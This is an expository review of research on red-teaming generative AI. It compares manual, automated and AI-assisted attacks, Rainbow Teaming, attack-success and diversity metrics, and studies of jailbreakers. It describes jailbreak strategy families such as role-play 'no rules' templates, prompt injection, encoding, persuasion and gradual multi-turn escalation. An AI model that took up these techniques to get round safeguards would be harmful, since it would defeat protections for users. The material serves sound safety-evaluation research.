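# Human and automated red-teaming of generative AI: what studies of practitioners show

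## Human, automated and AI-assisted red-teaming: the basic terms

Red-teaming means probing an AI system with adversarial inputs to find harmful, biased or faulty behaviour, preferably before the system reaches the public. Generative AI systems produce text, images or sound on request, and the input is usually a written prompt. The behaviour being tested is the output, which might be a slur, a stranger's phone number or help with a crime. The word *practitioner* covers anyone who red-teams for a job or for research, whatever their title.

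The attacker in red-teaming can be a person, an AI model, or a person working with one. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) counts all of these as red-teaming if the exploration is structured. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six publicly reported exercises, on systems including GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria for success. Some organisations ran a single round, while others used the first round to decide what to examine next.

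Unlike red-teaming, a benchmark uses a fixed set of test items and a fixed scoring rule, which makes models' scores easy to compare. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), written by members of Microsoft's red team, points out that a benchmark can only measure harms that somebody has already described. The Microsoft team looks for harms that nobody has described yet. To find out whether a model could run a scam, they connected it to speech software and gave it persuasion tactics to use on a caller, which no existing test covered. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) likewise recommends outside human testers where nobody yet has enough experience to know what a good benchmark would measure. OpenAI's outside testers found that GPT-4o's speech mode sometimes imitated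 the user's voice.

Red-teaming and benchmarking can contribute to each other. For example, a team that saves its successful prompts and replays them on the next model has made a benchmark. But the two support different claims. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe much red-teaming as a kind of existence proof, in which one harmful reply shows that the system can produce it but not how often it will.

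### Origins

The term "red team" comes from the military. The US armed forces used it as early as the 1960s for the side that modelled the Soviet Union in exercises against a "blue team" of Americans. Computer security specialists later adopted the idea for simulated break-ins. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, argue that this history still narrows the field's idea of a threat, usually to a hostile person trying to break the system. That idea doesn't easily cover harms that ordinary users encounter by accident, such as a model treating a dialect as a sign of low status.

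Two papers from 2022 set the pattern for red-teaming language models. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, used one model to write questions for a chatbot and a classifier (a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text) to pick out the offensive answers. A one-line instruction yielded half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew offensive replies, more than 18,000 in all. The researchers then trained the question-writing model to provoke more offensive replies. In the most aggressive version the rate passed 40%, but the questions became repetitive, with 78% containing the word "invisible".

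Later that year Anthropic published a large study of human red-teaming, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The researchers paid 324 crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for a fee, to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and make it behave badly. After each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. At the end, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. The exercise produced 38,961 attacks, but about 80% of them came from roughly 50 people, so the dataset mostly reflects the habits of a much smaller group than the 324 who took part.

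### One attack, step by step

Suppose a practitioner wants to know whether a chatbot will write false news about a local election. They start with a *seed prompt*, in this case a plain request for the story. Most current chatbots would refuse it. The practitioner then tries a *mutation*, a rewritten version of the seed, which might recast the request as a scene in a play where a character drafts the story. The chatbot under attack, called the *target model*, may refuse, comply, or do something in between.

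A person or a program must then judge the response. Often this is done by a *judge model*, an AI model that decides whether a response counts as harmful. Borderline responses are hard to judge. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success*, give the example of a model that answers a request for fake news with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered car. A program that only looks for refusal phrases scores this as a successful attack, while a human reader may see nothing harmful in it. Such disagreements recur throughout the field. In the last step, revision, the attacker uses the response and the verdict to choose the next mutation, or drops the idea.

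The division into manual, automated and AI-assisted work depends on who writes and revises the prompts.

| Step | Manual | Automated | AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | Person writes or picks it | Program draws it from a dataset, or a model writes it | Person writes or picks it, sometimes from a dataset |
| Mutation | Person rewrites the prompt | AI model or program rewrites the prompt | AI model proposes; person directs, selects or edits |
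| Response | Target model | Target model | Target model |
| Verdict | Person, judge model or both | Usually a judge model or classifier | Person, judge model or both |
| Revision | Person | AI model or program | Person, with further AI proposals |

How attacks are scored does not determine whether red-teaming is called human, automated or AI-assisted. A person can write every attack by hand and leave the scoring to a machine. Machine scoring is common: of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 39 used a classifier, 35 used a language model as judge, and only 13 used human annotation, with some papers combining methods.

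Automated red-teaming usually uses three models. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) lists them as an attack model, a target model and a judge model, although the names vary from paper to paper. The process is a loop because results influence later attacks. *CART* (2026), an automated system of this type, uses each test to help choose the next one rather than replaying a fixed set of seeds.

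AI-assisted tools differ in which steps they leave to the user. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) built the PersonaTeaming Playground and tried it out with practitioners. The user writes a *persona*, a short description of a person, and a model rewrites the seed prompt to suit it. The user can then edit the result or ask for more ideas. Amplio, the tool in *Exploring Empty Spaces* (2024), helps people expand a collection of test prompts. One of its three methods shows the user a list of themes connected with a chosen sentence, with sliders for adding or removing each theme, and then generates new sentences that the user can edit or delete.

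### Categorical mutation and Rainbow Teaming

Without constraints, a model that rewrites prompts tends to repeat whatever worked last, as with the "invisible" questions. *Categorical mutation* counters this by making the model choose from fixed lists of risk categories and attack styles. The best-known version, *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), adapts an evolutionary search method called MAP-Elites.

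The program stores prompts in a grid, with ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, along one side and ten attack styles, such as role play or misspelling, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. In every round the program takes a prompt at random and picks a different cell as its destination, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly. A *mutator* model rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the destination's risk category and then to fit its attack style. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the original prompt. Otherwise the target model answers it, and a judge model compares that answer with the one that the destination cell's current prompt produced. The cell then holds whichever prompt produced the more unsafe answer.

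Samvelyan and colleagues chose to compare prompts head-to-head because a numerical score has a maximum, and two prompts that both reach it can't be ranked. The program performed worse when it couldn't move prompts between cells. A prompt that works for planning a crime may need only a small change to work for hacking.

The method has no cell for a harm that nobody put on the list. It also keeps only one prompt per cell, which discards good alternatives. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) instead lets a cell hold every prompt that passes a quality threshold.

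### Attack success rate and diversity score

The *attack success rate* is a simple fraction:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attempted attacks

The word "attack" can mean a single attempt or a seed prompt together with its mutations, and the success rate depends on which is counted. In an invented example, a practitioner tries 4 mutations of each of 10 seed prompts, making 40 attempts. Six attempts, from 4 different seeds, draw harmful replies. The success rate is 6/40, or 15%, if attempts are counted, and 4/10, or 40%, if seeds are counted. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

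Chouldechova and colleagues show how much repeated tries can raise an attack's measured success rate. If a prompt succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1% and 392 tries, that chance is 98%. They took the figure of 392 from a published comparison of two attack methods, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the higher rate had 392 tries per goal, while the other had one.

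Rainbow Teaming measures success as the share of prompts in its final grid that draw unsafe replies. After 2,000 rounds against two of Meta's openly available Llama models, that share was about 92%. It covers only the 100 prompts that survived the search, so it shows how much of the grid the search filled with working attacks, not the chance that the next attempt will succeed.

Success alone would reward the "invisible" trick, so researchers also measure repetition. The usual *diversity score* is

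diversity score = 1 − Self-BLEU

where Self-BLEU is the average word overlap between the prompts in a set. It derives from BLEU, a measure that compares machine translations with human ones. Suppose a set contains "write a rude poem", "write a rude letter" and "explain why teachers fail". The first two share three of their four words, an overlap of 0.75, and neither shares a word with the third. The average over the three pairs is 0.25, so the diversity score is 0.75. Replace the third prompt with "write a rude song" and the score drops to 0.25.

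Word overlap is a crude measure of variety. "Compose an insulting verse" and "write a rude poem" have no words in common, so a set of those two prompts would get the maximum variety score of 1 even though both ask for the same thing. Researchers also calculate overlap differently, so comparing scores from different papers means little. Perez and colleagues recorded each question's highest overlap with any question in a sample, while Deng and colleagues used pairwise overlap of single words.

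### Hard cases

If a person writes 500 prompts by hand and uses a short program to send them overnight, this is manual red-teaming with automated delivery, because a person wrote every attack. If the program also creates new variants in response to failures, the red-teaming is automated even without an AI attacker, because the program is now writing and revising the attacks.

This distinction causes problems in the largest comparison of manual and automated attacks. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, studied the logs of Crucible, a site where users try to break protected language models in set challenges. The logs did not directly record who or what wrote each prompt, so the researchers inferred it. They counted sessions with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, as automated, and sessions with 10 or fewer as manual.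 They then used a statistical classifier and two language models to sort the less obvious sessions, partly from the text of the prompts. A script that quickly sent handwritten prompts could therefore be counted as automated, and a person slowly pasting in a chatbot's suggestions could be counted as manual. The researchers think they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated. They also found 187 cases in which a user mixed manual and automated sessions on the same challenge, which they called "hybrid" and counted as automated in the main comparison.

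A useful test for telling AI-assisted red-teaming from automated red-teaming is whether a person sees individual prompts or results during the run and can change what the target model receives next. This works better than asking whether a person directed the run in advance, for example by choosing the seed or writing the persona, because people direct automated runs in advance too. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) stress in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that people still write the instructions an automated attacker follows. A session in which the user accepts every AI suggestion unchanged still counts as AI-assisted under this test, but only barely. Such a session mostly shows how well the model writes attacks, so a study of assistance needs to record how often people edit or reject the suggestions.

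OpenAI's "mixed methods" raise a milder version of the problem. People write a first set of prompts, and a model then uses them to generate more. It is clearest to label the first stage manual and the second automated.

### What each kind of study can show

Interviews can show why a team tests for one harm and ignores another, or where its prompts come from. They depend on what people remember and are willing to tell, and they cannot establish that one method works better than another. In a *think-aloud study*, participants say what they are thinking while they work, so a researcher can learn why someone kept only half of a suggestion. Deng and colleagues used this design with 11 practitioners, who all worked manually for about 10 minutes, then used categorical mutation for 10, then personas for 30. In the last stage they had more practice, more time and perhaps less energy, so the study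 cannot isolate the effect of personas.

A counterbalanced experiment gives participants the methods in different orders, so that practice and fatigue affect each method about equally. Randomising the order serves the same purpose, though less exactly in a small sample. The Amplio study randomised the order for 18 experienced red-teamers at Apple. All three of its methods involved AI help, so its results can rank kinds of assistance but don't show whether assistance is better than working alone.

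Attack logs provide large samples. Crucible's logs cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users over 400 days. About 2% of individual attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they took on, so the success rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per attempt or per challenge. Logs record what users did but not why. Crucible's users also chose to take part, and one of them made more than a sixth of all the attempts. Simulations with AI attackers give researchers the most control, because researchers can change one instruction and keep everything else the same, but simulations cannot show how a person would have reacted to the same wording.

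| Study | Participants or material | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | No human attackers; one model attacks a chatbot | Automated attacks with a classifier as judge |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 US crowdworkers | Manual attacks; workers rate their own success |
| *Exploring Empty Spaces* | 18 red-teamers at Apple | Three AI-assisted methods in randomised order |
| Mulla and colleagues | 1,674 users of a challenge site | Analysis of attack logs |
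| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | 22 practitioners who design or evaluate red-teaming datasets | Semi-structured interviews |
| Deng and colleagues | 11 industry practitioners; six target models | Think-aloud study in fixed order; separate automated tests |
| Feffer and colleagues (2026) | 228 earlier exercises and methods; AI attackers | Review of instructions; 22,500 simulated attacks |
| Wan and colleagues | 76 papers; 2,080 model responses | Literature review; eight automated judges score the same responses |

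## How red-teamers work without AI help

A person who red-teams by hand has to decide what to ask for, how to word it and what to change after a refusal. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) distinguish the *strategy* behind these decisions from the *technique*, the concrete thing the person tries. Role play, for example, is a strategy, and one technique within it is a widely shared template that tells the chatbot to act as an AI with no rules. If the developer trains the chatbot to refuse that template, the red-teamer loses the technique but can still try other roles, so strategies tend to last longer than techniques.

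The word "strategy" can make red-teaming sound more planned than it usually is. Few of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed worked like a military strategist, who knows when and why to use an approach as well as how. Most worked out their approach as they went along. The researchers coined the names of the strategies when they sorted the interviews, while most names of techniques came from the interviewees. A few interviewees objected even to the word "toolbox", because it implies that people know what a tool does before they use it.

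### How the practice began

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. They started with the people most active in online discussions of *jailbreaks* (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) and asked each interviewee to suggest others. The group included researchers at large technology companies, a penetration tester (someone hired to break into computer systems), a game designer, an artist and a person who handled inventory on a cannabis farm. The interviewees had no agreed name for what they were doing. Six called it prompt engineering, four called it red-teaming, and others' terms ranged from "fairness evaluation" to "spellcasting".

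The researchers settled on the term "red-teaming" and described five features of it. It seeks out a model's limits, is non-malicious, is manual, is a team effort, and needs an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to mix things together without knowing why they work. The non-malicious and manual features partly reflect whom the researchers chose to study. They were interested in people who wrote prompts by hand, and they recruited people who shared their results openly, so they were unlikely to meet anyone who used a program or meant harm.

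Most interviewees attacked chatbots in their own time, chiefly out of curiosity and for fun. One described falling into a "trance state" of trial and error for an hour or two without having planned to start. Another couldn't get a chatbot to write a fight scene between Tolkien's Tom Bombadil and the comic-book hero Drax, so asked for a story in which the two sit in the woods and discuss their feelings. The interviewee found this much more entertaining than the fight would have been. Many were worried about the technology, including one who wanted the public to see how quickly a clever opponent could get past its safeguards. Outside rewards also motivated some interviewees, who red-teamed for a living, hoped to do so, or enjoyed the attention that a successful post brought.

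Red-teamers' goals fell into three groups. Some people played games, such as getting a model to give a forbidden recipe. Some wanted material for posts, articles or art. Others looked for risks, which the researchers sort into security holes, bias, toxic language and untruthfulness. The goal affected what counted as success. Professionals looked for ways the system failed, while hobbyists often just wanted it to do what they asked.

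*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a larger survey, found some of the same motives among roughly 900 ordinary chatbot users. Of these users, 14.2% had tried a jailbreak to explore the chatbot's limits, 13.4% for entertainment, and 13.2% to get specific information that the chatbot wouldn't give them. Inie and colleagues don't list that last motive, perhaps because people who publish jailbreaks care more about the jailbreak than about the answer.

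### Five families of strategies

Inie and colleagues sorted what they heard into five families containing 12 strategies.

| Family | Strategies | What the red-teamer does |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encoding; prompt injection; stylising | Puts the request into code or a cipher, imitates the developer's own instructions, or changes the tone |
| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation; Socratic questioning | Distracts the model, asks for a little more each time, or asks naive questions that may draw out prejudice |
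| Possible worlds | Emulation; world-building | Describes an imaginary computer, or a setting in which the request would be acceptable |
| Fictionalising | Switching genres; re-storying; role play | Asks for a poem or forum post, redirects a story already under way, or assigns a role |
| Stratagems | Scattershot; meta-prompting | Generates the response again, starts afresh or raises the randomness; asks the model itself for ideas |

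They count 35 techniques under these strategies, although one, using characters that signal the end of a text, appears under two headings.

The families of attack require different kinds of knowledge. Hiding a request in code requires some familiarity with computing, but persuasion does not, and several interviewees described it much like persuading a reluctant person. This was new in computer security, where attackers had usually needed technical skill. One interviewee challenged friends and family to try it as a game.

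Stratagems depend on knowing how the models behave. A chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones, so a conversation that has gone wrong can be hard to fix. One interviewee said that once werewolves are in a model's story, the only remedy is to go back to a point before they appeared. Regenerating a response many times is another stratagem, but it can produce misleading statistics. An interviewee described people who got 12 toxic responses from 100 tries with one prompt and concluded that the model was "12% toxic", although the figure applied only to that prompt, which somebody had chosen because it worked.

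Meta-prompting is a borderline case of manual work, because the model supplies part of the attack. People were asking chatbots for help attacking chatbots in the first weeks of the practice, before there were special tools for it.

A few people worked more systematically. One interviewee listed ten or twenty lines of attack along one side of a spreadsheet and attributes such as race, age and disability along the other, then tried the combinations to see where the model failed most. *Rainbow Teaming* later automated a similar grid. Another interviewee used a spreadsheet to score models against each other. Most interviewees kept no organised record of their prompts or the responses, though many thought they should. They relied on scattered documents, phone apps and memory.

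Better records would have helped, because prompts stopped working quickly. During the study, interviewees saw developers block attacks from week to week. By the time Inie and colleagues published the journal version in January 2025, many of the techniques no longer worked on the most popular models, partly because the people who found them had shared them openly. The list of techniques is best read as a record of how the practice began. Its broad strategies have held up better, and later classifications by other researchers largely overlap with them.

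### Experts and novices on the same task

Enthusiasts' accounts of what they do don't show how other people would manage. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible, and recorded what each person typed. GPT-3.5 is an OpenAI model that is now long out of date.

Participants first rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers called the 46 people who answered 1 to 5 novices and the 46 who answered 6 to 10 experts. Within each group, 23 people had to write their prompts alone and 23 could ask ChatGPT for help. Nobody saw an example of a jailbreak beforehand. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked, but each attempt had to be a new conversation, so they had little chance to get past the model's refusals gradually. Everyone received a $15 gift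 card.

Yu and colleagues had human annotators score each response from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer, then calculated each participant's best score and total score. Experts were more likely than novices to reach a best score of 2 or 3, and their totals were generally higher. Some novices got only refusals. The paper presents these group results in charts, without averages, so it is hard to say how large the experts' advantage was.

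Of the 46 novices, 39 started by asking directly for the fake story, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. All of these requests failed. Then 21 of the novices made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and those failed too.

Most experts imitated jailbreaks they already knew. They reused familiar excuses, such as claiming to test how the model handled controversial topics, and even the names of imaginary AI models from well-known templates. Yu and colleagues report that 41 experts, or 95.3%, did this, but 41 of the 46 experts is 89.1%. The reported percentage would be correct for a group of 43.

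Novices who got further often arrived at similar strategies without having seen them, and their versions were more varied. Some claimed that the fake story would protect somebody from harm, a type of excuse the researchers hadn't found in their earlier collection of jailbreaks. Every participant who tried this got at least one detailed answer. The researchers suggest that novices were more inventive because known examples hadn't influenced them. The study didn't vary which examples people had seen, so it can't confirm this explanation, but the possibility is a reason not to recruit only experienced people.

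Access to ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to participants' best scores (p = 0.12, above the researchers' threshold of 0.1). Yu and colleagues conclude that people don't need AI help to succeed, which is fair because people who worked alone often did. But the help may still have had a modest effect, which a comparison of two groups of 46 people can easily miss.

The expert label also needs some caution because participants rated themselves. Few gave themselves 8 or higher, so the "experts" were mostly people who thought they knew a fair amount. About a third of all participants (33 people) said afterwards they were astonished that anyone could manipulate the model this way.

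Before the user study, the researchers tested 448 jailbreak prompts from websites and forums on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2. They combined the prompts with 161 harmful requests and generated five responses to each combination they tested. Most responses were refusals. The average success rate ranged from 20% to 29%, depending on the type of jailbreak, and prompts that mixed several strategies did best. This measure is generous because it counts anything short of an outright refusal as a success, including responses with almost no useful content. Longer prompts did somewhat better, with a correlation of about 0.21 between length and success rate.

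### Red-teaming as the making of datasets

By the middle of the decade, many people encountered red-teaming through datasets of attack prompts or conversations that researchers can run against multiple models. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or use these datasets. Not all of them write attacks by hand, and one defined red-teaming as using one language model to attack another. Their accounts are still relevant to red-teaming without AI help, because people choose which harms to include, where the prompts come from and what form an attack can take, even when a model writes the final wording.

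The researchers searched two public sites for red-teaming datasets and identified 107 eligible people. They ranked these people by how often others had downloaded, starred or cited their work and invited 76, starting at the top. Of the 22 who accepted, all had a background in computer science and 15 were PhD students. The researchers invited 16 people from industry, but only three agreed to take part. The findings therefore apply mainly to academic work that others have noticed and reused.

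Twenty of the 22 thought of red-teaming as a search for prompts that make the model fail. There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so people who see it this way care about the attack success rate, how much of the range of prompts they have covered, and whether their prompts really differ or only swap a few words. The other two thought of it as detecting bad content. One looked for replies that contradicted earlier ones, and the other looked for hate speech that users had coaxed out of a chatbot. They began with a definition of the bad output and measured how accurately a system identified it.

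Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the split to training. They trace the search view to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, and the detection view to the study of natural language. Their interviewees' backgrounds fit this only loosely. Fourteen described their expertise as language models or natural language processing, and only four as machine learning or reinforcement learning, yet 20 took the search view. Much of the research literature they were joining treats red-teaming as a search, and this may have influenced them as much as their training did.

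The interviewees also differed in the length of the attacks they studied. Nineteen worked on *single-turn* attacks, which consist of one prompt and one response. Only three worked on conversations, and two of them took the detection view, so just one of the 20 who wanted to search the whole space of possible attacks worked on conversations.

This omission matters because some attacks depend on a series of messages. The interviewee who studied conversations explained that a model may refuse a dangerous request made all at once but answer it after several turns in which the user hides the purpose. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite earlier work in which certain models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English. The early red-teamers Inie and colleagues interviewed already worked this way, asking for slightly more with each message. A single prompt is easier to store, repeat and score,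 which may be why research on datasets has favoured it.

The interviewees built their datasets in three ways, and each led to a different definition of harm. Ten reused existing datasets, usually along with their categories. Someone who samples from BeaverTails, a widely used set of harmful questions, starts with its 14 categories and is unlikely to test for a harm outside them. Some interviewees reused data because little else was available when they began, and others because they wanted a fair comparison with earlier papers that had used the same data.

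Red-teamers who reused existing material still exercised some judgement. One interviewee favoured requests for illegal advice over fake news about celebrities, because crime seemed more serious. Another removed 100 prompts about copyright from HarmBench, a standard test set, because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them. Some filtered their data with an existing classifier, and so adopted its definition of harm. But few of them questioned the categories themselves.

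People who built a dataset from scratch usually picked categories from published lists, based on what they wanted to test. One team collected social stigmas by asking people about them and reading earlier papers, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. This could exclude a stigma that matters mainly in another country, even if nobody had decided it was harmless.

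Four interviewees used a third method, collecting real conversations between people and chatbots. One of them set 22 categories of risk before the sessions began. Another read users' attempts first and then grouped them into six types. Setting the categories in advance keeps the work close to the research question, but an unexpected harm may not fit any of them. Grouping afterwards can catch such a harm, although the result depends more on how one researcher reads the conversations.

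### Trial and revision, borrowing, and running out of ideas

In all three studies, people try something, look at the response and try again. Most of Inie and colleagues' interviewees spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on one attack, and they stopped when the output seemed good enough, because they had no other way to tell they had finished. Dataset builders also relied on their own judgement when revising. One read samples of a model's responses to get an impression of its behaviour, then changed the attack program accordingly.

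Yu and colleagues recorded at least 766 failed prompts from the 92 participants in their user study, an average of at least eight each. After the study, the researchers fed 766 of these prompts into an automated rewriting system, which got a fake story from 729 of them, with up to 100 rounds of rewriting for each. Many of the failed prompts could therefore have been fixed, but the people who wrote them had stopped or moved on to something else. The 37 that never worked were short, simple requests from people's earliest attempts.

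Borrowing is just as common, though the reasons differ. Inie and colleagues' interviewees took ideas from one another on Twitter, Reddit and private group chats, and were careful to give credit. One member of a professional team said they had started from an academic framework, found it of little use for systems that produce text, and gone back to doing what Twitter users did. Yu and colleagues' experts borrowed because they expected known prompts to work. The dataset builders borrowed partly so that other researchers could compare results.

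People have continued to share attacks online that red-teamers can borrow. *PrompTrend* (2025), which describes a system that monitors online communities for new attacks, found that 42.9% of the jailbreaks in its data appeared first on Discord, a group-chat service, although the share depends on which sites the system monitors. Only 2.8% of the attacks from Discord succeeded in the researchers' tests. A borrowed prompt gives a red-teamer a starting point but will often need further work.

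Different people's attacks can be very similar. Of the 448 prompts that Yu and colleagues collected, 359 (80%) asked the model to play a role or imitate another AI system. Many were versions of one template with a different name for the imaginary system. Datasets can be repetitive too. One of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees found that the BeaverTails dataset lists more than 100 harmful actions, but that most of the entries reword the same few.

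There is less evidence that individuals run out of ideas. The clearest comes from Deng and colleagues' study, where several practitioners found AI suggestions useful when they kept returning to the same strategies. The earlier studies offer only hints. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees would retry a prompt in every synonymous wording they could think of. Another said that the hard part was finding something worth doing, and that ideas came easily once somebody supplied a goal. If that is typical, a red-teamer who is stuck may need a new goal more than a new wording. Nobody has yet tested this by watching people work alone long enough to see when and how they run out of ideas.

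### Who is missing, and what people leave out

Inie and colleagues interviewed people, overwhelmingly men, who attacked chatbots in public and liked talking about it. The researchers approached 12 people who weren't men, but only four agreed to an interview. The makeup of the sample may have affected which harms came up. Several interviewees doubted that offensive language was the most serious problem, and one said that racist output didn't matter much. People who are more often the targets of such language might have ranked the harms differently.

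Yu and colleagues recruited almost equal numbers of men and women, but none were over 45 and all had already used ChatGPT. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recruited almost nobody in industry and nobody from outside computer science. None of their interviewees had worked with experts from other fields on red-teaming. *Organization Matters* (2025) provides some of the missing evidence on workplaces, drawing on 15 interviews with red-teamers in companies and universities.

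None of the three studies set out to recruit crowdworkers who follow a company's written instructions, or doctors and lawyers who test a model on questions from their own work. Yet Feffer and colleagues reviewed 38 manual red-teaming exercises and found participants ranging from crowdworkers to licensed professionals, with sessions lasting from half an hour to two weeks. The groups that the three studies did not seek out may rely less on known jailbreaks and more on knowing what a dangerous answer in their field looks like.

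What people report may also differ from what they do. Inie and colleagues asked interviewees to share their screens and demonstrate an attack, so the study didn't rely on descriptions alone. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues chose interviews because companies and universities keep unpublished red-teaming confidential and watching people doesn't reveal their reasons. To limit wishful recollection, they read each person's published work beforehand and asked about specific decisions in it. This helps more with choices that appear in the publication than with attempts people abandoned.

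One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees said that gradual escalation usually worked in the end. A participant in Yu and colleagues' study suggested the same strategy in the survey after the session, but hadn't tried it. When the researchers tried it, the model began refusing about halfway through. The models and requests were different, so neither account disproves the other, but a plausible description of a strategy is weak evidence that it works.

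Memory can also make red-teaming seem easier than it is. A professional whom Inie and colleagues interviewed could not recall the team ever failing to break a model, but Yu and colleagues' records contain hundreds of failures on a single easy target. Both can be accurate, because someone who gets through on the ninth attempt will probably remember the attack as a success.

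## Attack success: who breaks models more often

The most recent large comparisons found that automated attacks succeed more often than human ones, although a careful comparison as late as 2024 found the opposite. Attack programs have improved a great deal since then. But researchers have also given people and programs different amounts of time, different access to the target model and different numbers of attempts, so the differences in success rates partly reflect these unequal conditions.

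### Two earlier results

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had experienced red-teamers attack a small Llama model protected by four defences. The red-teamers tried to elicit 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. Each had up to 30 minutes per behaviour, in a conversation of any length. A second person could then start again, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. The researchers compared the red-teamers with six existing attack programs, and counted a behaviour as an automated success if any of the six elicited it.

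People succeeded more often than automated attacks on three of the four defences, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. On the fourth, a closed system called Cygnet, people elicited 70.4% of the behaviours tested. Cygnet's developers had reported 0% for automated attacks, but Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly because the tests differed.

The programs in this study sent single prompts, while about 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. The result may therefore reflect the advantage of conversation over single prompts as much as that of people over programs. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, an automated attack that uses multiple turns, because nobody had released its code. On the other hand, two of the six programs could use the target model's internal calculations, which the people couldn't see. The researchers urge caution about the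 comparison.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured how much faster people work with an AI tool. They built a classifier to reject story sentences in which a character gets hurt, then paid contractors to write injuries that the classifier would miss. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score, and a language model suggested replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score. Contractors could also write their own text.

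Contractors needed an average of 20 minutes to find a successful attack without the tool and 13 minutes with it. After the researchers trained the classifier on earlier attacks, including attacks made with the tool, the averages rose to 44 minutes without the tool and 26 with it. The 44-minute figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes, but the tool clearly remained useful after this training.

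Minutes per successful attack is a good measure because it includes the time people spend on failed attempts. But the result may not carry over to commercial chatbots, because the tool needed the classifier's exact scores and internal calculations, which a practitioner testing another company's model usually can't get.

### Crucible: automation ahead on most challenges

Across the 30 challenges in the Crucible logs, Mulla and colleagues report a success rate of 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones. These are percentages of *user-challenge pairs*, each covering everything one user did on one challenge, so someone who solves a challenge on the 300th attempt counts the same as someone who solves it on the first.

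The table lists hybrid and purely automated cases separately. The numbers of solved pairs are calculated from the published percentages and totals.

| Approach | User-challenge pairs | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated sessions only | 160 | 123 | 76.9% |
| Hybrid: automated and manual sessions | 187 | 118 | 63.1% |
| Any automation (the two rows above) | 347 | 241 | 69.5% |
| Manual sessions only | 6,280 | 2,992 | 47.6% |

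More than half of the "automated" pairs are therefore hybrids, and including them lowers the automated success rate. If the hybrids counted as manual instead, the success rates would be 76.9% for automated and 48.1% for manual, and the gap would grow from about 22 points to 29. Neither grouping is quite right, because the published totals don't show whether a script or a person made the successful attempt in a hybrid pair.

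Few users automated their attacks. The paper's summary reports 5.2% of users, but this is actually the share of user-challenge pairs (347 out of 6,627). Elsewhere the paper reports 3–5% of users. People who can write an attack script may also be better at red-teaming or more determined, and the study measured neither trait. The manual group includes everyone who tried a few prompts out of curiosity and left. About 41% of all users never solved a challenge.

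Mulla and colleagues describe another kind of selection. People tend to automate the harder challenges, because they have no reason to write a script for one they can solve by hand in five minutes. This doesn't seem to have distorted the overall success rates much. By a rough calculation from the published table, about 48% of the automated pairs would have succeeded at the manual rate for each challenge. That is almost the same as the actual manual rate, so the mix of challenges can't explain why automation did better, though differences between the people who chose each approach still could.

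Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, but many of these comparisons involve very few people. The 100% automated success rate on the Pieceofcake challenge comes from a single user. On two challenges, Deeptweak and Popcorn, nobody succeeded by hand, while about half of those who automated did. Unusually large shares of users automated their attacks on these two challenges, 48% and 85%.

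#### How the labels affect the result

The researchers' method of identifying automation also favours it. They defined a session as a series of attempts by one user on one challenge, with no gap longer than five minutes. Their statistical classifier relied most heavily on the number of requests in a session. But making more attempts raises the chance of solving a challenge, whether a person or a program writes them, so the classifier's labels partly separate persistent users from casual ones.

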